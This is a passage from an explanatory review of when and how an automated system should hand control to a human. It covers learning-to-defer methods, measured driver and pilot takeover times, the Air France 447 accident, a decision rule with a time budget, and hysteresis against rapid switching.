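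Sensors might provide some of this information. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), people remotely operated a two-armed robot, and one group received assistance that adapted to their detected emotional state. On one task, this group was in a less negative state than another assisted group and did not feel less in control. They were slightly less satisfied overall, which the researchers attribute to the short time the system had to adapt to each person. The study used real participants, but its system adjusted the amount of help and did not decide when to hand over. A person's emotional state also reveals little about whether they know the aircraft's height and speed.

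### The human variables in each method

None of the deferral policies in this section was tested on people receiving its handovers live. The table shows what each method includes about the person and where the human data came from. Only the 2014 model includes the person's knowledge of the situation. The time budget column is empty because none of the methods compares the time a person needs with the time available. Separate work on the timing of takeover requests does make that comparison.

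| Method | Accuracy | Workload | Availability | Time budget | Knowledge of the situation | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learning to defer | estimated for each input | – | – | – | – | simulated or recorded answers |
| FALCON (Zhang and colleagues) | assumed fatigue curve | cases taken so far | – | – | – | simulated |
| Mou and colleagues | estimated from the input and recent results | only through its effect on results | – | – | – | simulated, partly with recorded drift |
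| Alves and colleagues | estimated beforehand | limit for each expert | – | – | – | simulated |
| Wu and colleagues | learned during use | fixed share of cases | – | – | – | recorded answers from one annotator |
| Dang and colleagues | learned during use | – | list of available experts | – | – | generated experts and recorded answers |
| Saketos and colleagues | assumed perfect | length of the queue | space in the queue | – | – | simulated |
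| *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* | modelled as the effect of human control | modelled | states that allow a takeover | – | modelled as awareness | probabilities in a model |

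## What does a person need in order to take over control safely?

To take over safely, a person has to notice the request, work out what is happening, and bring the vehicle under control in the time available. The deferral policies in the previous section represent almost none of this. Researchers have measured these steps mostly in driving, timing more than 4,500 people as they took over from automated cars. There is less evidence on pilots, but it is more informative about what happens after they take the controls.

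### From the request to stable control

Suppose the autopilot of the light aircraft in the first section requests a takeover at 500 feet. The pilot goes through six stages:

1. **Notice:** hear the alert while talking to a controller.
2. **Look:** find the runway and check the instruments.
3. **Understand:** realise that the camera has lost the runway and the aircraft has drifted left.
4. **Decide:** continue the landing or climb away.
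5. **Act:** take the controls and make a first input.
6. **Stabilise:** put the aircraft on a steady path and keep it there.

The stages can overlap, and a person under pressure may act before understanding anything.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar sequence for drivers up to the first input. Researchers can time when a driver's eyes move, when they reach the road, when the hands reach the wheel, and when the driver intervenes. The usual measure, takeover time, ends at the intervention, which many studies define as the moment the driver turns the steering wheel by 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by 10%.

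Takeover time measured this way leaves out stage 6 and doesn't show that stages 3 and 4 took place. Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, defines the end point as the driver's first conscious input. But a steering angle of 2 degrees looks the same whether the driver steered deliberately or in panic. In several experiments in the meta-analysis, drivers with little time or a high mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. The published times are therefore best read as a lower limit on the time a person needs.

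### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies, which reported 520 average takeover times under different conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. To find out what makes drivers take over faster or slower, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same study.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
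| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| Driver could anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Some request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |
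| Vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

An asterisk marks results from five or fewer studies. Using a handheld device affects the takeover much more than doing a visual task on a fixed screen, probably because the driver has to put the device down and move their arms. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found that changing arm posture took longer than perceiving and processing the request. Age had no clear effect.

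Takeover times are harder to interpret because drivers take longer when they have a larger time budget. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, found average takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. Drivers used roughly two fifths to half of the time available. When they are not in a hurry, they check the mirrors and adjust their seat before taking over, so a long takeover time can mean that the driver was either slow or careful.

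Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers are the most likely to crash. Times tended to vary more between drivers in conditions with longer averages, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. In one experiment that Liang tabulates, young drivers in medium traffic took 3.32 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.44. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses and is common for reaction times, about 2 in 100 drivers would need more than 7 seconds, and 1 in 1,000 would need about 11.

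The slowest takeovers probably take longer in real driving than in these studies. Reported averages leave out drivers who never responded, and most of the studies tested each driver more than once, which speeds up later responses. A driver facing a first real takeover has not had that practice. Earlier reviews called a time budget under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and 10 seconds adequate. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend any figure, because accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

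### A time budget for each driver

Since drivers and situations vary so much, Liang proposes that the car should set a new time budget for each takeover:

1. Predict how long this driver will take in this situation.
2. Add a buffer.
3. Request the takeover that long before the system reaches its limit.
4. Measure how well the takeover went, and use the result to adjust later budgets.

If the predicted takeover time is 5 seconds and the buffer is 3, the car requests a takeover 8 seconds ahead. A driver who needs 7 seconds still has 1 to spare, but one who needs 9 runs out of time. Underestimating the takeover time is therefore much more dangerous than overestimating it. Overestimating it can also cause problems, since a driver who sees nothing wrong may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

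Liang developed the prediction model by testing 57 people in a driving simulator, with three levels of traffic and three kinds of secondary task. The most useful finding is that once the model included drivers' own ratings of their spare mental capacity, adding 13 characteristics of the driver didn't significantly improve the predictions. Spare capacity mattered more for how well people took over, while awareness of the situation mattered more for how fast they reacted. Drivers can't fill in a questionnaire before each takeover, so a car would have to estimate their spare capacity from something else.

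Mostafavi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From Drivers*, suggest reusing data from past takeovers instead of training a prediction model. Their system looks for takeovers with a similar driver, task and traffic, picks the one that went best, and reuses its time budget. If the new takeover goes badly, the system corrects the budget by the difference between the two takeover times. For example, if it reuses a 7-second budget from a driver who took over in 3 seconds, and the new driver takes 4.5, the corrected budget is 8.5 seconds. If the system finds no similar case, it allows 4 seconds. The researchers call this conservative, but it is well below the 7 seconds that an earlier review considered the minimum for a distracted driver. They are still validating the system.

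Both proposals learn from takeover times that depend partly on how much time the car offered. If a driver takes longer because there is no hurry, the system could overestimate how long they need. Liang also limits the thesis to takeovers the car can predict, such as at the end of a motorway section. If an obstacle suddenly appears, the car needs an automatic fallback. Similarly, a landing system could plan a handover for haze reported ahead, but not for a camera that fails at 200 feet.

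### Startle and surprise

An unexpected request to take over can impair the person who receives it. Startle is an emotional and bodily response to something sudden, intense and possibly threatening, such as a loud bang. It begins with a reflex within about a tenth of a second and continues as stress if the threat persists. Surprise is a response to something that doesn't fit the person's expectations, which they then have to make sense of. *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) proposed a model of how each affects pilots. Lightning in a storm can startle pilots without surprising them, while a sudden autopilot disconnection can do both, according to Inside Science's account of the model.

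Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate the effects of startle and surprise. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight scenarios alone in a moving simulator of a light twin-engined aircraft. The scenarios included an engine failure, a lightning strike, a blank main display and cargo breaking loose. While flying, the pilots listened to numbers and clicked a button once for odd and twice for even. Afterwards they rated how startled and how surprised they had been, on separate scales from 1 to 5.

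Responses were 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point on the startle scale, so even the scale's full range would account for only about 0.2 seconds. Surprise had no significant effect of its own. After adjustment for startle and surprise, the engine failure still slowed responses by 0.26 seconds compared with a normal take-off. It also lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points. Flying a malfunctioning aircraft by hand probably took up more of the pilots' attention than the shock did.

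The pilots' responses soon recovered after the lightning strike and the blank display, which required no intervention, but remained impaired throughout the 28 seconds of measurement after the engine failure, the cargo shift and a flap fault. This difference matters for handovers because a takeover gives the pilot a flying task at the same moment they learn of the problem. In the approach example, a request at 200 feet leaves about 16 seconds.

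Surprise did matter in an experiment that tested flying itself. In *The Effect of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues had twenty airline pilots recover from an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. After practising in predictable scenarios, each pilot recovered once when expecting a stall and once when not. They had significantly more trouble following the recommended recovery steps when the stall surprised them. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, the journal version, describes a moving simulator that also modelled how the aircraft behaves after a stall. These results don't really conflict with those of the number-classification experiment, because a pilot can classify numbers as odd or even without understanding why the aircraft is behaving strangely,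 but has to recognise a stall to recover from it.

Less predictable training may help. Landman (2018) randomly assigned twenty airline pilots to varied, unpredictable practice or to a control group, then gave them a surprise test. Landman told PsyPost (2018) that the results were "very promising", because variety forces pilots to make sense of what is happening, but this is a researcher's assessment of their own small experiment.

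### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the French accident investigators, the BEA, concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The measurements disagreed and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier, so two copilots had to take over.

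The pilots had to take over flying while the airspeed displays were wrong. The automatic thrust also disconnected, and the flight controls switched to "alternate law", a mode with fewer automatic protections against dangerous manoeuvres. The BEA's history of the flight gives the following sequence.

| Seconds after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The pilot flying says "I have the controls" and makes a nose-up and left input. The stall warning sounds briefly, twice. |
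| 11 | The other pilot says they have lost the speeds. |
| 13–20 | The other pilot reads out the warning messages in a disorganised way. |
| 31 | The left airspeed display becomes correct again, at 223 knots. The aircraft is near 37,000 feet and climbing. |
| 44 | The roll is under control and the nose has come down to about 6 degrees. |
| 46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot flying selects full thrust and makes nose-up inputs. |
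| about 60 | All three airspeed displays agree, at 185 knots. |
| 92 | The other pilot takes control. The pilot flying takes it back almost immediately. |
| 97 | The captain returns. The speeds then become invalid and the stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| about 132 | The pilot flying lowers the nose. The speeds become valid and the stall warning starts again. |
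| 263 | The recording ends. |

The crew made their first input almost as soon as the autopilot disconnected, which was excellent by the measure used in driving studies. But that input raised the nose when the aircraft had been flying level. The crew came closest to stabilising it after 44 seconds, then lost control for good. They had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, several times longer than the time budgets in most driving experiments. Their own inputs also affected how much time they had, which a time budget fixed in advance does not allow for.

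The crew had a good deal of information available. The other pilot noticed that they had lost the speeds and that the aircraft was climbing, and repeatedly asked the pilot flying to descend. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. But according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the cockpit had no direct display of the angle at which the wings met the air. The warning also became misleading early in the descent, because it stopped when that angle was extreme and resumed when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

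The investigators describe a minute in which the crew's failure to understand the situation and the breakdown of their cooperation made each other worse, until the crew suffered a "total loss of cognitive control of the situation". Neither inattention nor lack of practice fully explains this. The crew had been discussing the weather, and had warned the cabin about turbulence four minutes before the disconnection. Both copilots had also practised flying with doubtful airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, yet the crew was not prepared for this failure. One accident can't show how often a prepared crew would have coped, but it shows that a fast response and recent training are not enough.

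### Estimating whether someone is ready

A system that could recognise an unready person might warn them earlier or keep control for longer. It could use gaze and head position to tell whether someone is looking at the road or the instruments, but not whether they understand what they see. Posture indicates how far their hands must move to reach the controls. The person's current task is easy to record, and using a handheld device predicts a much slower takeover. Heart rate and other bodily signals indicate arousal, but startle, surprise and other stress can produce similar readings. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* calls for research to tell them apart.

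DeepTake combines several of these sources in a neural network. Its developers, Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, supply it with the driver's biometric signals, answers to a survey before the drive, the type of secondary task, and data from the vehicle. The network makes three predictions:

- **Intention:** whether the driver will respond to the request.
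- **Time:** whether the takeover time will be low, medium or high.
- **Quality:** which of three classes the takeover will fall into, judged by how far the car moves sideways.

According to Mostafavi and colleagues, DeepTake predicted takeover intention with 96% accuracy, takeover time with 93% and takeover quality with 83%. Pakdamanian and colleagues report that earlier systems were between 61% and 79% accurate, which they consider too low for practical use.

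DeepTake's labels limit what these figures mean. Its takeover time ends when the driver presses two buttons on the steering wheel, which shows willingness to take over but requires no steering. The quality label suits one manoeuvre, swerving around an obstacle. A sideways movement of 3.5 to 7 metres counts as high quality, more than 7 metres as medium, and less than 3.5 metres as low because the car has stayed in the blocked lane. A pilot landing in a crosswind would need different labels. The accuracy of the intention predictions also depends on how often drivers respond. If they responded to 90% of requests, a system that always predicted a response would be right 90% of the time.

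Even an imperfect estimate could be useful. In the invented example from the first section, the autopilot succeeds 80% of the time, an attentive pilot 95% and an inattentive one 50%, and the pilot is attentive on 60% of occasions. If an estimator identifies the pilot's state correctly with probability a, whichever state it is, and the system hands over only to pilots it judges attentive, the overall success rate is

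0.68 + 0.21a.

A perfect estimator gives the 89% calculated earlier, and one that is right 83% of the time gives about 85%. If the estimator is right less than about 57% of the time, the system would do better never to hand over. An estimator that works well in a simulator could therefore be worse than none if it works poorly in real use.

Findings about takeovers will probably hold less well outside the conditions in which they were studied. Mostafavi and colleagues cite two recent studies, each led by a researcher named Liu, in which models that predict takeovers did worse outside their training conditions. In the meta-analysis of takeover times, only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. People in a simulator know they can't be hurt, which may make them slower. But they also tend to expect something to go wrong, as Sharma and Ganuthula point out about simulator studies of pilots.

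Takeover times differ between simulators and real roads, but the reason isn't clear from the field data. Liang cites 1,143 takeovers from manufacturers' tests of automated cars in California and calculates an average time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. These were test drivers, whose experience and alertness may explain much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that simulators may still correctly show which conditions slow people down, even if the times are wrong. If so, a designer could use simulator results to choose what to measure, such as whether the driver is holding a phone, but would need recordings from real vehicles to set the threshold for calling someone ready.

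### What a handover message should contain

The best evidence about handover messages concerns how to get someone's attention. Sound and vibration work much faster than a visual signal alone, and drivers also respond faster when they can anticipate the request. But a sudden loud alarm can startle the person responding. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a false stall alarm impaired the pilots for about as long as the faults that required manual flying did, possibly because the noise continued. An early, moderate alert followed by a more urgent one would be a reasonable compromise, but none of the driving or pilot experiments described here tested it.

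Researchers have much less evidence about what the message should contain. Requests that indicate where the hazard is did not shorten average takeover times. Zhang and colleagues note that they could still improve the quality of the takeover, which their analysis didn't measure. This is plausible because information about the hazard should help a person understand the situation and decide what to do more than it helps them start moving their hands.

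Air France 447 suggests that a pilot taking over needs to be told what has failed, what still works, what the aircraft is doing, and what they must do and by when. The crew had many separate warning messages, but reading them aloud did not produce an explanation. In the landing example, a useful message could be "Camera guidance lost. Height and speed good. Left of centre line. Take control by 100 feet." For Air France 447, it could have named airspeed as the unreliable measurement and shown the last steady flight attitude, about 2.5 degrees nose-up. Nobody can know whether that would have saved the flight, but it would have given the pilot flying a safe target for his first input while he worked out the rest.

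## How early should a model ask for a handover?

A model should request a handover early enough that the person will probably be in control by the time they are needed, which often means before anything has gone wrong. The standard deferral rule doesn't allow for this lead time, because it compares the model and the human on the present input and assumes that the human is ready immediately.

Suppose the light aircraft in the landing example is descending towards haze that reaches up to 200 feet. Above the haze the camera images are clear, so a rule based on the current image leaves the autopilot in charge. At 200 feet the images get worse, and the autopilot's chance of a failed landing rises to 10%. A pilot who was already flying would fail only 2% of the time, so the system requests a takeover. But the pilot isn't already flying, and has about 16 seconds to take control.

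### A rule with a time budget

After a request, the person is either ready in time or not. Let p be the probability that they are. Three expected losses then matter:

- **L(human):** the loss if the person takes over in time.
- **L(late):** the loss if the system hands over and the person isn't ready in time.
- **L(model):** the loss if the model keeps control to the end.

The system should hand over if

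p · L(human) + (1 − p) · L(late) < L(model).

With p = 1, this is the standard rule. Solving for p gives the break-even point,

p = [L(late) − L(model)] / [L(late) − L(human)].

In the landing example, suppose each loss is the chance of a failed landing, with L(human) = 0.02, L(late) = 0.5 and L(model) = 0.10. The break-even p is 0.40/0.48, or about 0.83. If p is 0.60, the chance of a failed landing after a handover is 0.012 + 0.200 = 0.212, more than twice the chance with the autopilot left in charge. If p is 0.95, it is 0.019 + 0.025 = 0.044, less than half the chance with the autopilot.

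The time budget affects the result through p, the share of takeovers the person completes within that time. In this table, the pilot must be in control by 100 feet, and the values of p are invented.

| Height at request | Time budget | p | Expected loss of handing over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 feet | 65 s | 0.99 | 0.025 |
| 330 feet | 37 s | 0.95 | 0.044 |
| 255 feet | 25 s | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 200 feet | 16 s | 0.60 | 0.212 |

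The rule based on the present image triggers a handover request at 200 feet and has the worst result in the table. Adding p to the rule at that height avoids the bad handover, but the autopilot then continues into the haze, at a loss of 0.10. To reduce the loss to 0.044, the system has to predict at 330 feet, while the images are still clear, how the haze will affect its performance. L(model) therefore has to cover the rest of the approach, not just the present image.

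A designer who plans for the average person will overestimate p, because some people respond far more slowly. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer, Zimmermann and colleagues) repeats a warning against considering only the average driver. For the young drivers in medium traffic from the previous section, a time budget equal to their average takeover time would give a p of about 0.58, if their times followed the same log-normal distribution. The definition of "ready" matters just as much. *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which drivers needed around 40 seconds to regain stable control, many times longer than the usual takeover time.

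The break-even point also depends on what happens after a failed handover. If the autopilot could climb away safely when the pilot didn't respond, L(late) might fall from 0.5 to 0.12, and the break-even p would fall from 0.83 to 0.20.

### Waiting for an answer

The rule above is a special case of an older and more general one. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, calculate the expected value of asking a person, waiting until time T, and then letting the software decide if no answer has come:

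∫ from 0 to T of P(t) · [Q_human(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) · [Q_software(T) − W(T)].

P(t) describes how likely the person is to respond at time t, Q is the expected quality of a decision, and W(t) is the penalty for waiting until t. If the person's decision quality is constant and waiting carries no penalty before the deadline, the first term becomes −p · L(human) and the second becomes −(1 − p) · L(late). The full version also covers cases where the penalty grows gradually or the person decides better after more thought.

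Scerri and colleagues needed the general version because simpler ones had failed when their own research group used them. Each member had a software assistant that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user for presentations. The first version learned from past choices when to leave a decision to the user, much as a trained rejector does. But after asking, it waited indefinitely for an answer, even while colleagues were waiting in the meeting room. The researchers then made the assistant decide if the user didn't answer within five minutes. One assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out, and another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

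Their solution uses a Markov decision process to plan a whole sequence of actions in advance. The assistant can ask the user, take the decision back, or accept a penalty for postponing the deadline and ask again. They used it around the clock for several months, over many thousands of decisions, and judged its choices consistently sensible. The assessment was their own, but it involved real users who could fail to answer, whereas most work on deferral uses simulated experts.

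In a landing, the system can postpone the deadline by breaking off the approach and flying another. Suppose an automatic climb has an expected loss of 0.01 and gives the pilot several minutes, so p rises to 0.99. The total expected loss is then about 0.035, even if the system starts the climb at 200 feet, where an immediate handover would have an expected loss of 0.212.

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends transfer-of-control models of this kind for current AI agents that use software tools. It lists human availability among the uncertainties that the models must account for.

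### Deferring now or one step later

A system that can request a handover at any moment has to compare requesting it now with requesting it a little later or never. In the landing example, suppose that at 500 feet the forecast probability of the haze is f. Without haze, the autopilot's loss is 0.001. Handing over at once gives a loss of 0.025 whether or not the haze appears, and is better than never handing over if f is above about 24%.

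But suppose the system will know for certain by 330 feet whether there is haze. It could wait until then and hand over only if there is, at an expected loss of 0.044f + 0.001(1 − f). Handing over at 500 feet has a lower expected loss only if f is above about 55%. A system that did not account for the option of waiting would make many needless requests.

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, built this comparison into a deferral rule for medical treatment. The state is the patient's condition at a given time, such as a glucose level, or cell counts and viral load. A fixed model recommends treatments, and the rule decides at each step whether an expert should choose instead. The objective is the total reward over the whole course of treatment, with a cost c for each deferral. The method works as follows:

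1. From past treatment records, estimate how patients respond to each treatment at each time step, and how uncertain those estimates are.
2. Draw many possible versions of the patient's future behaviour from the estimates.
3. Start at the last time step and work backwards. For each state and version, calculate the expected total reward if the model acts now, and if the expert acts now. In both cases, let the deferral rule choose who acts at every later step.
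4. Find the share of versions in which the expert's total, minus c, is higher than the model's.
5. Defer if that share is above a threshold τ.

The method already accounts for later deferrals, so it compares deferring now with waiting one step. After an expert takes a step, the rule decides again whether to defer, so control can return to the model.

The researchers tested the method on three kinds of data. The first was an artificial course of treatment with eight states and 15 steps. One state had a reward of −5 and the others +1. The model made its mistakes in three harmless-looking states, and those mistakes raised the chance of reaching the bad state. The second was a diabetes simulator with 15-minute steps, in which the patient's characteristics gradually changed. The third was a set of records from 32,960 people with HIV. In one HIV test, deferring meant switching to the second-line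 drugs in medical guidelines. In the other, it meant using a treatment that clinicians had suggested for a different subtype of the virus.

This table gives the average total reward, with the share of steps deferred in brackets. The "one step" version evaluates each deferral only by its immediate reward.

| Task | Full method | One step | Expert alone | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 8.03 (51%) | 5.58 (100%) | 5.49 | −1.80 |
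| Diabetes | 36.93 (40%) | 36.82 (41%) | 34.24 | 13.20 |
| HIV, second-line drugs | 14.79 (34%) | 9.67 (53%) | 14.12 | 5.84 |
| HIV, other subtype | 8.75 (46%) | 4.59 (34%) | 5.63 | 3.29 |

Looking ahead made a large difference on the artificial data and the HIV records, where the harm from a bad choice appears much later. It made almost no difference for diabetes, where a dose's effect shows quickly. With no penalty for deferring, the one-step version deferred on the artificial data only in the bad state, after the mistakes had caused harm.

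An earlier version of the work, *Pre-emptive learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021), measured how postponing the first deferral affected the variance of outcomes on artificial data. When the method would have deferred at the start, a delay of one step increased the variance almost as much as a delay of thirteen.

In this work, "early" means before the patient is harmed. It allows no time for the expert to get ready, because the expert acts in the same step as the deferral. The expert is also a simulated or estimated policy, not a live clinician. Treating the handover as immediate is a reasonable simplification when steps last 15 minutes or several months. For a pilot, a designer would have to add the time since the request to the state, so that control transfers some steps after the deferral. The backward calculation could then find the best moment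 to ask.

### Switching between a driver and a machine

In driving, control may pass back and forth many times on one journey. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, represent this with a two-layer Markov decision process. The state contains the traffic situation and whoever had control at the previous step. In the first layer, the switching policy chooses who has control now, and that driver chooses an action. In the second layer, the action changes the traffic situation. The objective is to minimise the expected value of

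Σ over t of (R_t + U_t + S_t),

where R_t is the cost of what happens on the road at step t, U_t the cost of using whichever driver is in control, and S_t the cost of a switch, if there is one. Separating the layers lets the algorithm learn about the drivers and the road separately, so it can reuse its knowledge of the road for a new driver.

At first the algorithm has no data on how either driver behaves. Before each trip, it finds the behaviours consistent with the data so far, assumes the most favourable of them, and plans backwards from the end of the trip. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues proved that its total excess cost grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so with 100 times as many steps, the average excess cost per step falls to about a tenth.

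They tested the algorithm in a driving simulation with three lanes and trips of ten steps. The penalty was 2 for driving on grass, 4 for hitting a stone and 10 for hitting a car. They trained the machine on empty roads. The simulated human estimated the penalty of each position ahead, with random errors, and steered towards the lowest. As a result, the human drove better in heavy traffic and the machine drove better in light traffic. Over 20,000 trips, the algorithm learned to switch to the human as traffic increased. With one driver it did about as well as a general-purpose learning algorithm, and with ten drivers who shared the same road data it did clearly better.

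The simulated human takes over immediately and drives as well after a switch as before it. The policy therefore gains little by switching before the traffic gets heavy, and the experiment can't show how early to ask a real driver to take over. The researchers acknowledge that people often change their behaviour after a switch. The algorithm also learns by trying handovers, including bad ones, which would be hard to justify on a real road.

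### Planning for a safe handover

A third approach looks for trouble along the planned route. *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) proposes a design for machines such as self-driving cars. Its state is a simplified description of the world, including the car's position and speed, and its actions are manoeuvres such as changing lanes. A planner simulates the car's intended decisions in this simplified world, and logical rules rate how dangerous each sequence of future states would be. The objective is to find situations that the car can't handle reliably, early enough either to warn the driver or to avoid the handover by choosing another route, an option that the other methods leave out.

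The 2020 paper proposes an experiment but reports no results. In 2021, Wiehr and colleagues ran a version of it with 23 people in a driving simulator. The participants played a game on a tablet until a beep told them to take over, 15 seconds before a construction zone. In two of the four conditions, a spoken notice came 15 seconds before the beep, as if a planner had foreseen the problem. The researchers scripted the notices, so the study tested the value of early warning and not the planner.

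Sixteen participants ranked the beep alone as the worst condition, and 13 ranked the early notice with an explanation as the best. When the notice came seems to have mattered more than what it said. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 1.70 for the early notice with an explanation and 1.87 for the early notice without one, a difference that wasn't significant. An explanation given only after the beep averaged 2.83, and one participant said it had made them forget to take over.

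Participants also felt less time pressure with the plain early notice than with the beep alone (2.5 against 6.6 on a 20-point scale). This result is tentative, because a test across all the workload and trust ratings together found no significant difference. The study doesn't report whether anyone drove better, but Wiehr and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a sound well before the request made drivers look at the road more and put their other task aside sooner.

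### Forecasting the model's own failure

All of these methods depend on predicting how badly the model will do later, but confidence and out-of-distribution scores rate the present image. In the landing example, that image is still clear at 330 feet, when the haze is about 20 seconds and 750 metres ahead.

Some failures are easier to foresee than others. Wiehr and colleagues estimate that giving 30 seconds' notice requires information about the road 300 to 800 metres ahead. A map can show a construction zone, and other cars could report an erratic driver, but they consider it unrealistic to predict 30 seconds ahead that somebody nearby will run a red light.

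A system that treats an uncertain forecast as certain can do worse than always handing over to the expert. In Joshi and colleagues' first HIV test, using a single best estimate of the patient's future instead of many possible versions cut the reward from 14.79 to 9.31, well below the expert's 14.12. Another poor forecast, which assumed that patients' responses to treatment stay the same over time, led the system to defer at every step on the artificial and diabetes data, where it did about as well as the expert alone.

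More data won't always make the forecast more precise. In one example from the diabetes simulator, only about 1% of the uncertainty in the outcome came from gaps in the model's knowledge, and the rest came from the patient's variability.

An earlier request gives the person more time but usually relies on a less accurate forecast. Suppose, again with invented figures, that haze affects 20 approaches in 1,000. A forecast at 330 feet detects 18 of them and raises false alarms on 2% of the 980 clear approaches, or about 20. An earlier forecast, at 500 feet, also detects 18 but raises false alarms on 10% of the clear approaches, or 98.

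At 330 feet, nearly half of the requests are justified, which is above the rule's minimum of 43%. Handing over is therefore right, though it prevents only about one failed landing in every 6,000 approaches. At 500 feet, only about 16% of the requests are justified, and the minimum is 24%. Handing over at every alarm would cause about one extra failure per 1,000 approaches, even though the pilot is ready 99% of the time.

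A milder response to a doubtful forecast is to ask for the pilot's attention at 500 feet and leave the autopilot flying. A prepared pilot needs less time to take over, so the system can wait for better information before requesting a handover. The driving study suggests that people would welcome such a warning, but its effect on p has to be measured with real pilots.

If no available time budget brings p above the break-even point, the system must keep control and carry out a fallback it can complete without the person, such as climbing away on its other instruments. It should alert the pilot at the same time, but the manoeuvre must not depend on the pilot's response.

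## How can rapid switching between model and human be prevented?

A system can prevent rapid switching, called chatter, by requiring stronger evidence to reverse a handover than to start one, by waiting before it acts, or by penalizing every switch. Each of these methods can also delay a handover that the situation requires. The rule in the previous section determines whether a handover is worthwhile, but if a system recalculates it several times a second, slight noise in a score may reverse the decision.

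### How often a noisy score switches control

Suppose the monitor in the landing example produces a confidence score ten times a second. The autopilot flies when the score is above a threshold, and the pilot flies when it is below. In light haze, the average score equals the threshold, and each score has independent, normally distributed noise. Each score then has an even chance of falling on the opposite side of the threshold from the last one, so control switches about five times a second.

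Hysteresis replaces the single threshold with two. The system hands control to the pilot when the score falls below the lower threshold, and takes it back only when the score rises above the upper one. Between the two thresholds, control doesn't change. If each threshold is two standard deviations from the average score, each sample has a 2.3% chance of causing a switch, so the average time between switches is 44 samples, or 4.4 seconds.

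The drawback is a delay, which the last column of the table gives as the time the average score takes to reach the lower threshold if it starts in the middle and falls by one standard deviation every two seconds.

| Distance of each threshold from the middle | Average time between switches | Time for a slow decline to reach the lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (single threshold) | 0.2 s | 0 s |
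| 1 standard deviation | 0.6 s | 2 s |
| 2 standard deviations | 4.4 s | 4 s |
| 3 standard deviations | 74 s | 6 s |

Even with three standard deviations, control would switch two or three times in the last three minutes of an approach.

Real noise is rarely independent, because consecutive camera images look alike. Correlated noise causes fewer switches. If neighbouring samples have a correlation of 0.9, a single threshold causes about 1.4 switches a second instead of 5. If the correlation takes about five seconds to fade, thresholds at two standard deviations cause roughly one switch a minute. But a slow error that crosses a threshold leaves the wrong party in control for longer, and taking more samples hardly helps because they repeat the error. Engineers therefore need to measure the switching rate on recorded approaches, because they can't predict it from the noise in single images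 alone.

### What each remedy costs in time

In the previous section, a handover request at 255 feet left the pilot 25 seconds, barely enough for the handover to be worthwhile. If the score declines as in the table, thresholds at two standard deviations could delay that request by up to four seconds, although a low noisy sample will often trigger it sooner. A full four-second delay would move the request to about 230 feet and leave the pilot 21 seconds, too few for the handover to be worthwhile.

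A designer can avoid this delay by leaving the lower threshold where the single one was and raising only the upper one, so that only the hand-back to the model is delayed. However, this can cause needless handovers. If the score hovers around the lower threshold, the request for the pilot to take over comes within a fraction of a second. With the upper threshold four standard deviations higher, the pilot would then have control for most of an hour before noise alone returned it to the model.

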